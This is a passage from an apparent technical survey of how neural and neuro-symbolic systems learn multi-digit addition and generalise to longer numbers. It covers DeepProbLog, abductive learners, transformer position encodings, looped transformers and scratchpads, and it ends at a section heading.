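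A perfect score is stronger evidence here than it was for the Neural GPU. Manhaeve and colleagues used 1,024 test sums of 32 columns each, or about 33,000 columns in total and roughly 160 for each of the 200 cases. Even one wrong entry in the learned table would almost certainly have caused an error. If the table is right, the supplied program is right at every length, including on 999…9 + 1. But this guarantee comes from the repetition, which people wrote into the program. The networks learned only the table, and they had plenty of data for it. At training length 8, the 512 sums contain at least 2,000 columns, about ten per case.

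### Learning to read the digits

DeepProbLog's other addition experiments supplied even more. In these, the numbers were images of handwritten digits, and the user gave the system the entire addition rule:

```
addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, X2), digit(Y, Y2), Z is X2 + Y2.
```

Only the predicate *digit*, which turns an image into a number, had to be learned. The training labels gave the total but not the two digits. If the total is 3, the system computes

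P(total = 3) = p(0)q(3) + p(1)q(2) + p(2)q(1) + p(3)q(0)

where *p* and *q* are the network's probabilities for the first and second image. Training raises the probability of the correct total, and the network gradually learns to read the digits that produce it.

After training on 30,000 pairs, the system got 97.2% of totals right, compared with 93.5% for a conventional network that had to learn the whole task. With 300 pairs, the scores were 67% and 24%. Manhaeve and colleagues then put the digit reader trained on 30,000 pairs into a program for two-digit numbers, which scored 93.4% without further training. When trained on 15,000 two-digit sums instead, the system scored 95.2%, while the conventional network scored 61% with the same data. *DeepProbLog* (2018), the original version of the work, used three-digit numbers for the longer test.

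These results show that a digit reader can be reused in longer sums, but the system learned nothing about addition, because the addition rule was supplied. Small reading errors would still lower its exact-match accuracy on long sums. At the error rate implied by its 97.2% accuracy on pairs of images, it would get only about 6% of 100-digit sums right, even though the rule is correct.

Supplying the rule of addition doesn't always make the digits easy to learn. When the total was given as a third image instead of a number, the network could satisfy the rule by reading every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0. Manhaeve and colleagues had to add a penalty to discourage the network from giving every image the same answer.

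### Learning the rule and the digits together

Dai and Muggleton (2020), in *Abductive Knowledge Induction From Raw Data*, set a harder task. Their system, Abductive Meta-Interpretive Learning, sees a sequence of handwritten digits and the result of adding them all up. It has to learn both to read the digits and what to do with them. The background knowledge includes operations for handling lists, adding two numbers and multiplying two numbers. Learning alternates between the rule and the digits:

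1. A neural network gives the probability of each possible digit for each image.
2. The system uses metarules to propose a program, such as one that adds up the list.
3. It works out which digits would make the program give the correct total. If three images add up to 6 and the network is confident that the first two are 2 and 3, the third must be 1. Reasoning backwards from a result to facts that would explain it is called *abduction*.
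4. The system keeps the program and digits with the best combined score, trains the network on those digits and starts again.

The two parts of the problem are hard to separate. For example, the digits 1, 2 and 3 with the result 6 fit both addition and multiplication. The system still learned a correct program with two rules. One rule replaces the first two numbers in the list with their sum and calls the program again. The other returns the answer when only one number is left.

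In *Inductive Learning of Complex Knowledge from Raw Data*, Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with NSIL (Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Learner), which found the same two rules. NSIL trains its network on all the digit combinations that fit the total, rather than on one best guess. The network read 98.4% of single digits correctly, compared with 95.3% for the earlier system.

Both systems trained on 3,000 sequences of two to five digits. The table gives the average difference between the predicted and correct totals. "Pre-trained" means that the digit reader was first trained on one labelled example of each digit.

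| System | 5 digits | 10 digits | 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 15.3 | 44.3 | 449.8 |
| LSTM with a built-in adding unit, pre-trained | 0.87 | 21.2 | 426.1 |
| Abductive Meta-Interpretive Learning | 0.51 | 1.30 | 6.59 |
| Abductive Meta-Interpretive Learning, pre-trained | 0.26 | 0.68 | 4.71 |
| NSIL | 0.21 | 0.55 | 3.96 |

The plain LSTM had not learned the task even at five digits, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of length. The average total at five digits is about 22.5, and always giving that answer would produce an error of only about 5. The LSTM with an adding unit is a fairer comparison because it did reasonably well at five digits. It failed at ten, while the two logic-based systems stayed close to the correct total even at 100.

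The logic-based systems' rules are right for any length, so their remaining errors come from misread digits. This is length generalisation, with an extrapolation factor of at least 20, but it differs from adding longer numbers because the lists got longer while each item was still a single digit. The systems received the addition of two numbers as a ready-made operation and learned to repeat it, so they didn't have to deal with columns or carries. They also needed thousands of examples. Learning the rule was still an achievement, since DeepProbLog, which received the complete program for the same task, had not finished training after 72 hours.

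NSIL also learned to add two single digits, but "+" was in its background knowledge, so it only had to select the right operation. Cunnington and colleagues tested how the number of available operations affects learning time on a related task, where the answer is the second digit if the first is even, and otherwise the second digit plus 9. With a small set of operations, NSIL found the rule in about 8 minutes. It took 16 hours when they added subtraction, multiplication, division and separate operations for adding each number from 1 to 8. Without "+" or an equivalent, a system would have to build addition from simpler operations, which would require a longer program and therefore a much larger search.

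## Transformers and the problem of lining up digits

The Neural Programmer-Interpreter and DeepProbLog worked on sums whose digits were already in columns. A transformer usually receives a sum as a single row of symbols, such as 653+49=, and has to work out which digits belong in the same column. This was the main obstacle to adding longer numbers. In 2023 and 2024, researchers largely overcame it by giving the network each digit's place value, and the best extrapolation factors for addition rose from just over 1 to more than 6.

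### How a transformer finds a digit

A transformer writes its answer one symbol at a time. Before writing each symbol, it collects information from the earlier ones through *attention*. Each layer turns every symbol into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network then compares the query at the current position *t* with the key at each position *i* up to that point:

score(t, i) = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + q₃k₃ + …

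Here the *q*s are the numbers in the query at *t*, and the *k*s are the numbers in the key at *i*. A high score gives position *i* a large weight, and the weights add up to 1. Attention returns the weighted average of the values, so if one position has nearly all the weight, the network has in effect looked up the symbol there. To write one digit of a sum, the network has to look up a digit from each number and determine whether there is a carry.

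The scores must depend on position, because otherwise two 5s in different columns would look the same. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, prove that a one-layer transformer with no information about position must give the same answer to any two sums made of the same symbols, for instance 12+34 and 21+43. Such a network could get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums and 0.13% of five-digit sums right.

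Even a network that knows the position of every symbol can fail on longer numbers. Suppose that both numbers have *n* digits and that every number, including the answer, starts with its units digit. When the network is about to write a digit of the answer, the matching digit of the second number is *n* places back from the last symbol in the row, and the matching digit of the first number is 2*n* + 1 places back. These distances are 20 and 41 for 20-digit numbers, and 100 and 201 for 100-digit numbers. A 20-digit sum with its answer takes up at most 63 symbols, so a network trained on sums of up to 20 digits has never had to look back 100 places. It can get every training sum right by learning a separate pair of distances for each length from 1 to 20.

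### One sum, numbered in two ways

Cho and colleagues use the example 653 + 49 = 702. They add a zero to the front of the shorter number and write the answer backwards, with an extra zero to leave room for a final carry. The table shows the usual position numbers and the ones they use instead.

| Symbol | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
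| Usual numbers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Shared numbers | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

In two-digit sums such as 58+67=521, where the answer is written in reverse, the usual position numbering always puts the units digits at positions 2 and 5. In the longer sum they are at positions 3 and 7. If a network trained only on two-digit sums still attends to positions 2 and 5, it will use the 5 from the tens column and the 0 from the hundreds column. Even worse, it has never trained on positions 10 to 12, because no two-digit sum is long enough to reach them.

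When digits of the same place value share a number, the network can follow the same rule at every step and look up the digits numbered *k* − 1 from a symbol numbered *k*. The equals sign is number 9, so the network looks up the digits numbered 8, which are 3 and 9, and writes 2. That 2 is also number 8, so the network next looks up the digits numbered 7.

The network can also work out the carry from nearby digits. A column produces a carry exactly when its output digit is smaller than the sum of its two input digits. In the tens column, 5 + 4 = 9 but the network wrote 0, so there must be a carry into the hundreds. Each new digit therefore depends on only five earlier ones, two from its own column and three from the previous column. This is true for sums of any length, including 999…9 + 1.

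The shared position numbers in the table begin at 5 because training starts the count at a random place for each sum. If the count always started at 1, short sums would leave the high positions untrained, much as Marcus's networks had an untrained input for the last binary digit. With random starts, a 10-digit sum can train position 150. The units column may also be at position 8 in one sum and position 130 in the next, which discourages the network from learning a different rule for each position. However, the researcher has to choose a highest position before training, and the network cannot do sums that go past it.

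### Is position encoding needed at all?

Most position encodings were designed for text and contain no information about place value. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, compared five options:

- *Absolute* encoding adds a different list of numbers to the symbol at each position.
- *Rotary* encoding rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions, so that the score depends on the distance between them.
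- *T5's relative* encoding adds a learned bonus or penalty for each distance, with a single value for all long distances.
- *ALiBi* subtracts a penalty that grows steadily with distance.
- The last option is to have no position encoding.

They trained networks from scratch on ten tasks, including addition, copying and sorting, with three seeds for each combination of task and position encoding. On most tasks the training examples had lengths up to 20 and the test examples had lengths up to 40. Nearly all the networks did well at the trained lengths. At longer ones, the networks without position encoding had the best average rank, followed by those with T5's encoding. Networks with rotary or absolute encoding did poorly.

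A transformer can do without position encoding because each symbol can attend only to itself and earlier symbols. If the row begins with a start marker and the symbol at position *t* gives equal weight to itself and every earlier symbol, the marker gets a weight of 1/*t*. Later layers can compute the position from that weight. This takes more than one layer, so it doesn't contradict Cho and colleagues' proof.

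Having no encoding may look better than it is, because Kazemnejad and colleagues trained absolute positions only on the early part of the range, so the later positions were new to the network at test time. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points this out and reports that absolute positions work better than none. But training every position does not solve the problem for addition. Cho and colleagues tried absolute positions with a random start, and these networks generalised poorly to longer sums, as did networks with no encoding.

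Work from 2026 supports leaving out the encoding for other tasks. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, trained networks to copy ten symbols after a delay of 15 to 25 places, then tested them with other delays. The rows stayed the same length, so no position was new. Networks with no encoding did best on new delays, and those with rotary encoding, the standard in large language models, did worst. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) shows that changing the encoding can also help. Networks trained with randomly chosen fractional positions could copy, reverse and sort longer lists than they had seen. At a larger scale, leaving out the encoding has limited benefit. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) reports that a language model with 1.1 billion weights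 and no encoding still got worse beyond its training length, though less than one with rotary encoding.

Copying requires finding a symbol a certain distance away, but addition depends on place value, which a digit's position in the row and its distance from other digits don't directly provide. This probably explains why changing or removing a general position encoding helped so little with addition. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* reports that Kazemnejad and colleagues' networks reached an extrapolation factor of only 1.125 on addition.

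### Labels for matching digits

Zhou and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers add longer numbers better when matching digits share a label, called an *index hint*. For example, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2+a3b9=a8b1. The network writes the labels in its answer too, so after writing "b", it can find the earlier *b*s and read the digit after each one, however far back they are.

*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* combined index hints with three other measures. All numbers started with the units digit. The position numbers were a random increasing selection from a range longer than any test sum, so the test contained no unfamiliar ones. The last measure was an encoding called FIRE, which adjusts each attention score by

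f( log(c × distance + 1) / log(c × current position + 1) )

where *f* is a small learned network and *c* is a learned number. (Near the start of the row, a learned minimum replaces the current position.) The fraction is always between 0 and 1, so a longer sum doesn't take *f* outside the range it has trained on.

After training on 30 million sums of 1 to 40 digits, the best of ten networks got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right, an extrapolation factor of 2.5. Without the index hints, networks with each of the four encodings tested did badly even on sums within the training range. Networks trained on up to 10 digits without hints often went wrong at 11 digits by adding a digit next to the correct one. The researchers then tried writing matching digits side by side, which had worked well for Reed and de Freitas's "easy" LSTM. But the transformer had to read all the pairs before finding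 the right one for each answer digit, so it still made alignment mistakes.

The range of lengths in training mattered a great deal. Networks trained on up to 10 digits did not generalise to longer sums. Those trained on up to 20 digits reached 25, those trained on up to 30 reached 45, and those trained on up to 40 reached 100. Network size mattered much less. A network with 5 million weights got 80% of 100-digit sums right, more than one with 268 million.

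### Same training, different seeds

The 98% result also depended on luck. The ten networks were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. All ten had almost no training error and added perfectly within the training range. But on longer sums, some were nearly perfect at 100 digits while others got nothing right at 90, according to the summary in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024).

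The order of the training data mattered too. The researchers combined three sets of starting weights with five data orders. Some starting weights gave good results with any order, but for others the results varied a lot with the order. Accuracy on long sums could also rise and fall during a single training run, while accuracy on short sums stayed the same.

As with the Neural GPU, training error doesn't predict which networks will add long numbers correctly. The usual methods for reducing over-fitting helped only a little, so the researchers had to test all ten networks on long sums to find the good one.

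### Place value as a position number

McLeish and colleagues encoded place value in the position numbers instead of adding labels to the row. In their method, *Abacus embeddings*, they wrote all numbers with the units first, without zero padding, and restarted the position count at each number. The units digit is therefore always counted first, the tens digit second, and so on. During training, the count started at a random value, as in the method of Cho and colleagues.

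The networks trained for one day on a single graphics processor, using 20 million sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. Across all longer combinations of lengths, up to 100 digits, an ordinary transformer with Abacus embeddings averaged 92.9% exact-match accuracy. A version that applied some of its layers twice and fed the input back in at each layer averaged 99.1%. Both figures are averages over three networks, so they depend much less on a lucky random seed.

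The range of the random start directly limits how long the numbers can be for the networks to add them reliably. In one experiment the count started anywhere from 1 to 101, so a 20-digit number could use positions up to 120. All five networks got at least 95% of sums right with numbers of up to 120 digits. With higher limits, the networks had trouble with the highest positions, which appear in training only when the start is near its maximum and the numbers are long.

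McLeish and colleagues also tested alignment on its own, with no digits to add or carry. The network received two rows of 0s and 1s, the longer one all zeros and the shorter one with a single 1. It had to output a row as long as the longer one, with the 1 in the same place as in the shorter one. Networks with Abacus embeddings generalised considerably better to longer rows than those with other encodings, which supports the view that alignment is a large part of the difficulty with sums.

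Cho and colleagues independently developed *position coupling*, the numbering in the 653 + 49 example, at about the same time. Their one-layer networks reached 70 digits after training on up to 10, 135 after training on up to 20, and 200, the longest length tested, after training on up to 30. They counted a length as reached if the median exact-match accuracy, usually over eight runs, was above 95%. From each run, they kept the version of the network with the lowest loss on 200-digit sums, so the long sums had some influence on the result, though much less than if they had reported only the best run.

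They also tested index hints with their own code, and the networks using them did not get beyond 50 digits. One reason may be that such a network has to connect each label to the digit beside it and write every label correctly. A position number is part of the digit's own input, and the network never has to write it.

Cho and colleagues prove that a single layer is enough in principle. If each symbol has *d* numbers inside the network, a one-layer transformer with coupled positions can add numbers of up to

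2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2 digits

where the brackets mean rounding down. With d = 57, that is more than a million digits. The proof constructs suitable weights by hand, so it doesn't show that training would find them.

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, extended the method to long lists of numbers. The network writes out a running total after each number. For 57 + 48 + 96, the full row is

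057+048+096=000>750>501>102

with the totals 0, 57, 105 and 201 written backwards. Each symbol has two position numbers. One gives the place value, and the other shows which number in the list goes with which total. The network then only ever has to add two numbers, the last total and the next number in the list. Networks with the same written-out totals but with FIRE or no position encoding failed completely on 13 numbers of 13 digits.

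The table compares the main results for addition.

| Method | Longest sums in training | Longest sums in the test | Exact-match accuracy | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints and FIRE (*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*) | 40 digits | 100 digits | over 98% | best of 10 |
| Abacus embeddings (McLeish and colleagues) | 20 digits | 120 digits | at least 95% | each of 5 |
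| Position coupling (Cho and colleagues) | 30 digits | 200 digits | over 95% | median of 8 |
| Position coupling with running totals (Cho and colleagues) | 10 numbers of 10 digits | 30 numbers of 30 digits | at least 90% | median |

Writing the units first should make long carries easy for a network that has learned the five-digit rule, but the tests in the table used random sums, so they do not show whether it does.

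### Why reversed answers and extra zeros help

*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes small transformers trained on three-digit sums. Networks that wrote the answer in the usual order never reached 100% accuracy, but those that wrote it backwards did. In the usual order, the first digit written can depend on every digit of both numbers, so the network has to work out all the carries before it writes anything. If it starts with the units, each step needs only the five digits described above.

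Even with reversal, Lee and colleagues' networks did badly on numbers longer than those in training. They also did badly on a length in the middle of the range when the training data skipped it, which suggests that they had learned each length separately.

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, question whether reversal makes networks learn addition the way people do. Their networks added four numbers from 0 to 999. Whether the answers were reversed or in the usual order, the networks learned the highest digit first and the units last, and they learned faster with the usual order. In sums of several random numbers, the highest digit of the answer is the only one statistically related to any single input digit, so gradient descent can start by learning it. When Zhao and colleagues replaced this digit in the reversed answers with a random one, the networks also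 failed to learn the lower digits.

This experiment did not involve longer numbers, so it doesn't conflict with the advantage of reversal at 100 digits. It suggests that the advantage comes from the rule the network ends up with, rather than from learning the digits in the schoolbook order. The order in which the answer is written still matters on long sums. With index hints and FIRE but answers in the usual order, accuracy fell beyond 60 digits.

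Padding with zeros makes matching digits easier to find. If all numbers are written units first, and the two being added have *n* and *m* digits, the matching digits are *m* and *n* + *m* + 1 places back. Two numbers of 1 to 20 digits can have 400 different pairs of lengths, so the network has 400 pairs of distances to learn, but only 20 if both numbers always have the same length. Padding also gives every column two digits, so the network doesn't have to learn that a missing digit counts as 0.

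These aids matter most for small networks. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, one-layer networks were nearly perfect with both padding and reversal. Without these aids, six-layer networks did better than one-layer ones, but with both they did slightly worse. Lee and colleagues found that a marker at the start and end of each sum could replace the padding, and McLeish and colleagues managed without padding.

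### When shared numbers are not enough

Shintani's very small transformer is a useful counterexample. It trained on every two-digit sum but failed at three digits. One version gave digits of the same place value the same position number. It correctly answered 0.2% of three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds, and none of the two-digit sums with an extra leading zero.

Position coupling had worked with a single layer, so the lack of layers can't be the whole explanation. Shintani used a simplified form of the method in a much narrower network, and wrote the answers in the usual order. Probably more important, all of Shintani's training sums had the same length. Cho and colleagues trained their networks on sums of at least ten lengths, so a rule that worked for only one length would have produced errors in training.

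Shintani also found that the network had instead learned to treat the hundreds digit as a sign of a carry. When two two-digit numbers are added, the hundreds digit is always 0 or 1 because it is the carry from the tens. The network still treated the digit this way after extra training on sums in the three-digit layout.

Training on extra sums aimed at this mistake made the network favor the true hundreds digit, while repeating the same amount of old data did not. The network still got fewer than 5% of three-digit sums completely right, because it now often combined the correct upper digits with the wrong lower ones. Further sums aimed at that problem raised accuracy to 54–70%, depending on where the carries fell, compared with 31–42% for a control. Even going from two digits to three can therefore involve several separate problems, and fixing the alignment may expose another.

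### How much did the networks learn?

*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* concludes that transformers have "no inherent limitation" that prevents length generalisation, but that they need the right data format and position encoding. The right format arguably contains much of the solution. The paper divides addition into finding the right digits and adding them with the carry, and calls the adding easier because it involves a limited number of cases. Index hints and shared position numbers help with the harder part, finding the digits.

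The researchers who designed these methods acknowledge this. Cho and colleagues describe position coupling as a way to instil the "known" structure of a task, and leave tasks with an unknown structure to future work. McLeish and colleagues write that Abacus embeddings provide "strong priors". In their sorting experiments, the embeddings outperformed FIRE on longer numbers but not on longer lists. They trained networks to sort up to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits. When the numbers grew to as many as 30 digits, networks with Abacus embeddings sorted 69% of lists correctly, compared with 55% for FIRE. When the lists grew to as many as 30 numbers instead, Abacus scored 10% and FIRE 21%. Abacus embeddings mark where a digit stands within a number, but not where the number stands in the list. Cho and colleagues similarly had to add a second set of position numbers to handle sums with more numbers.

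The position numbers, however, contain no arithmetic, such as the fact that 7 + 5 makes 12 or that a carry exists. The network also has to learn that matching position numbers are important, and Shintani's experiment shows that it may fail to. Cho and colleagues examined a one-layer network, trained on sums of up to five digits, as it added six-digit numbers. One part of its attention went to the two digits of the column being added, and another part went to the three digits of the previous column that show whether there is a carry. The network learned to split its attention this way without being told to, and the result is close to the solution that Cho and colleagues had constructed by hand for their proof.

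These experiments are good evidence that a transformer can learn arithmetic from short sums and apply it to much longer ones when it is given information about which digits match, but they don't show that it can discover place value from an ordinary row of digits. When researchers left that to the network, the extrapolation factor stayed close to 1.

Logic-based learners received the same kind of help, often more. DeepProbLog's column-addition program is a good comparison because in both cases a neural network had to learn the digit table from sums and their answers.

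| | DeepProbLog | Transformer with Abacus embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Which digits share a column | supplied | supplied, as matching position numbers |
| Working from right to left | supplied | supplied, by writing the units first |
| Repeating the step in each column | supplied | partly supplied, since the same weights write every digit |
| Passing on the carry | supplied | learned |
| The 200 cases of the addition table | learned | learned |
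| Training sums | 512 | 20 million |
| Limit on length | none, if the learned table is right | the highest position number in training |

The transformer had more to learn and trained on about 40,000 times as many sums. Patsantzis's complaint that users select background knowledge by hand for each problem applies to both systems. In ILP terms, shared position numbers amount to a background predicate that holds when two digits have the same place value. A logic program can use such a predicate with variables, so a rule learned from the tens column also applies to the thousandth column. A transformer with Abacus embeddings instead has to learn a separate list of numbers for each place during training.

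## Looped networks and written-out working

Position numbers help a transformer find the right digits, but it still has to work out the carries. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, while a carry can cross any number of columns. If each layer moves a carry one column to the left, a 12-layer network will fail when a carry has to cross many more than 12 columns. Writing the units first avoids this problem, but it remains for a network that writes the leftmost digit first or all the digits at once.

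In theory, a few layers could still be enough, because the carry into a column depends only on the nearest column to its right whose digits do not add up to 9, and attention can connect columns at any distance in one layer. But a network trained on short sums can fit them without learning a rule that works at any distance. Researchers have tried two more direct remedies: repeating the same layers more often for longer inputs, and having the network write out intermediate steps before the answer.

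### Repeating the same layers

Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, trained networks that add binary numbers like this:

1. The network turns each symbol of the sum into a list of 256 numbers. Blank symbols after the sum leave room for the answer.
2. A block of three transformer layers updates all the lists.
3. The network adds the original lists from step 1 to the updated ones and puts the result through the same block again. This *input injection* keeps the original sum available however many times the network loops.
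4. After a chosen number of loops, the network writes all the digits of the answer at once.

The Neural GPU was an earlier network of this kind, but its cells could exchange information only with their neighbours.

Binary addition suits this design because it can consist of one repeated step. Add each column without carrying, and put the carries into a separate number, one column further left. These two numbers have the same total as the original pair, so the step can be repeated until there are no carries left. Here is 111 + 001, or 7 + 1:

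| Round | Column sums without carries | Carries, moved one column left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0111 | 0001 |
| 1 | 0110 | 0010 |
| 2 | 0100 | 0100 |
| 3 | 0000 | 1000 |
| 4 | 1000 | 0000 |

Adding two *n*-digit numbers takes at most *n* + 1 rounds. Fan and colleagues wrote a version of this program in which a few transformer layers can perform each round. It also shifts the result one place towards the answer's position in every round, so it takes *n* + 1 rounds even if there are no carries.

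In training, the networks received sums of up to 19 digits, the answers, and the number of loops to use, which was *n* for an *n*-digit sum, but not this program. The same block therefore had to give the right answer after five loops on a five-digit sum and after six loops on a six-digit one, which favours a step that the network can reuse.

The looped networks' accuracy, averaged over five seeds, was still almost perfect on sums about 10 digits longer than any in training, an extrapolation factor of about 1.5. They gave the answer in the usual order and used no position encoding. An ordinary transformer with 60 layers failed at this length. But the required number of loops gave the looped networks some extra information about how to do the task. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that a full set of worked steps would provide more.

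### When to stop

A looped network also needs a rule for when to stop. Fan and colleagues mostly used the length of the sum. They also tried running the network for a maximum number of loops and choosing the answer it was most confident about:

chosen loop = the loop *t* with the lowest loss between the network's scores and its own answer at *t*

The loss is low when the network gives nearly all the probability to the symbols it writes. For addition, using this loss worked almost as well as knowing the length, because the networks tended to keep the right answer for some time after reaching it.

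A larger experiment in June 2026 found looped networks much less reliable. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, used Fan and colleagues' architecture and trained it on binary sums shorter than 20 digits, with 32 seeds. They tested it at every fifth length from 20 to 60 digits and compared four ways of setting the number of loops in training:

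- always 20 loops
- as many loops as digits, as in the 2024 experiments
- a random number of loops within 5 of the number of digits
- a learned stopping rule

For the learned rule, a small extra layer estimates after each loop the chance *r* that the network should stop there. The probability of stopping after loop *t* is then

P(t) = rₜ × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₜ₋₁)

In training, the program picks a stopping point at random with these probabilities and trains the network on its answer at that point. It also adjusts the extra layer to favour stopping points with a low loss. In the test, the network stops at the most probable point.

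The table gives average exact-match accuracy over all test lengths. The "best loop" column counts a sum as correct if the network had the right answer after any number of loops up to n + 2. This is not a usable stopping rule, because it requires knowing the answer. The last two columns also use the best loop.

| Loops in training | Accuracy with the network's own stopping rule | Accuracy at the best loop | Longest tested length with at least 90% accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds |
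|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 17.8% | 34.2% | 25 digits | 7.4 points |
| Same as number of digits | 14.3% | 22.1% | 20 digits | 9.9 points |
| Within 5 of number of digits | 29.6% | 30.9% | 25 digits | 5.9 points |
| Learned | 39.2% | 45.0% | 30 digits | 2.7 points |

Learned stopping gave the best results, but the 30-digit numbers on which it reached 90% accuracy were only about 1.6 times the longest training length. The networks with as many loops as digits did worse than Fan and colleagues' results suggest. Results varied so much between seeds that five may have been too few for a reliable average.

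Running more loops doesn't necessarily help. Networks trained with a fixed rule for the number of loops were often accurate only within a narrow range of loop counts, and their answers could keep changing with further loops. Zhechev and Walas's cellular automata had the same problem when left running. Training with a random number of loops made the answers more stable, probably because the network had to be right at several neighbouring loop counts. With learned stopping, raising the training limit from 5 to 10 loops increased best-loop accuracy from 26% to 49%, but with a limit of 20 it was 45%.

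On a copying task, networks that learned when to stop looping gave the most consistent results across seeds but had the lowest accuracy at the best loop, 43%, compared with 69% for networks that ran as many loops as there were symbols.

Long carries are unlikely to be the main cause of the failures on addition, because the longest carry chain in a random 60-bit sum averages only about five columns. The networks had no position encoding, so they may well have had trouble lining up the digits or moving the answer into place.

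### An adder compiled from a program

It is possible to make a looped transformer that adds correctly without training it at all. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, wrote a program for decimal addition by hand and used a compiler to turn it into transformer weights. The program marks the current digit of each number and the place for the next digit of the answer. In each loop, it does the following:

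1. Attention fetches the two marked digits.
2. A set of rules, which includes the addition table, gives the output digit and the new carry.
3. All three markers move one place to the left.

When no digits are left, the program writes the final carry and stops. It has 884 rules and takes N + 2 loops, where N is the number of digits in the longer number. Shaw and colleagues tested the compiled network on a sample of sums with 1 to 50 digits, and it got every one right. The program itself works at any length because it treats every column alike.

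Shaw and colleagues also checked which parts of the program short sums use. When they removed everything that sums of up to three digits never need, the remaining program still worked for numbers of any length. So sums this short use every rule that longer sums need. But this result applies to one particular program, and a network trained only on sums and answers could fit them with a different one.

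### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

A task is *expressible* by an architecture if some setting of the weights performs it correctly, and *learnable* from a kind of training if that training tends to find such weights. The compiled adder proves that a looped transformer can express addition, and Cho and colleagues' hand-built weights prove the same for a one-layer transformer with shared position numbers. Neither proof shows that gradient descent would find such weights.

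Shaw and colleagues measured this gap on *parity*, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. Like a long carry, parity can depend on a bit at the far end of the input. Their seven-rule program processes one bit per layer, reverses its answer at every 1, and works on strings of any length.

Shaw and colleagues then trained transformers on strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40 bits, where guessing would score about 50%. One network had 40 layers with shared weights, enough to run the seven-rule program on every test string. Trained only on strings and answers, it scored 54%. When they instead trained on traces of the program's internal steps, the score was 100%, but they trained only the part of the network that applies the rules and compiled the rest, so there was less to learn.

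The networks trained without traces behaved as if they counted the 1s and had memorized which totals were even. This method takes 31 rules for the training strings, but only one layer. It can work on a longer string with few 1s, but it fails on a string with more 1s than any in training. Training therefore seems to have favored a program with fewer layers over one with fewer rules. That is a poor bias for learning a procedure that needs more steps on longer inputs.

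Fan and colleagues' looped networks did learn parity from strings and answers. After training on strings of up to about 20 bits, they were nearly perfect on strings of more than 40. Fan and colleagues matched the number of loops to the string's length, while Shaw and colleagues' networks used the same number of layers for every string. The two designs differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that matching the number of steps to the length helps a network learn parity.

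### How much can the designer build in?

The million-bit adder in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* has much more of its structure built in. The paper argues that any system that generalises to all lengths must satisfy three constraints, which it takes from physics:

- *Locality*: information travels at a limited speed, so each cell can respond only to its neighbours.
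- *Symmetry*: the same rule applies in every place and at every step.
- *Stability*: the cells settle into a few discrete states, so small errors disappear.

Together, these constraints describe a cellular automaton. The network stops when no cell changes, so it needs neither the length of the sum nor a learned stopping rule.

The constraints left little for the network to learn. The two bits of each column were already placed together, and a binary column has only eight cases, since the two bits and the carry can each be 0 or 1. Training took about 24 seconds. The paper acknowledges that this speed depends on having the correct next state of every cell, and that learning from complete examples alone might require training through the whole sequence of steps. So the experiment doesn't show that the network could learn the rule from just sums and their answers.

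The claim that the constraints are necessary is less convincing. The paper says that adding this kind of symmetry to transformers, as position coupling does, stops helping at two to three times the training length. But Cho and colleagues used position coupling to train networks on numbers of up to 30 digits, and those networks could add 200-digit numbers even though they had access to the whole sum at once through attention.

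### Writing out the steps

The other remedy is a *scratchpad*, intermediate working that the model writes before its answer. A transformer makes another pass through all its layers for each symbol it writes, and it can read the symbols it has already written. A longer sum has more working, so it gets more computation. Scratchpads in the training data are much like the execution traces used for the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, except that they are ordinary text.

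Early results were discouraging. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of teaching language models to write out their steps. *Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on examples of the task, while *prompting* puts a few worked examples in the input and leaves the weights unchanged. The tasks were parity and short programs that set variables to true or false, not addition.

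- Fine-tuning on questions and answers gave nearly perfect results at the training lengths and poor results beyond them. A model with 64 billion weights extrapolated no better than one with 244 million.
- Fine-tuning on worked steps had the same problem with longer inputs.
- Prompting with worked steps was less accurate at familiar lengths, but accuracy fell much less as the inputs got longer.
- Fine-tuning on prompts that contained worked examples gave the best results, which were nearly perfect on longer inputs for some tasks.

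The fine-tuned models often made mistakes early in the working when the input was too long. These steps were the same as in a short problem, so the length of the working could not be the only cause. Anil and colleagues concluded that the main cause was distraction, meaning that the models had not learned to find the relevant bit among so many others. This resembles the alignment problem that arises when adding numbers.

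### A scratchpad for 4324 + 139

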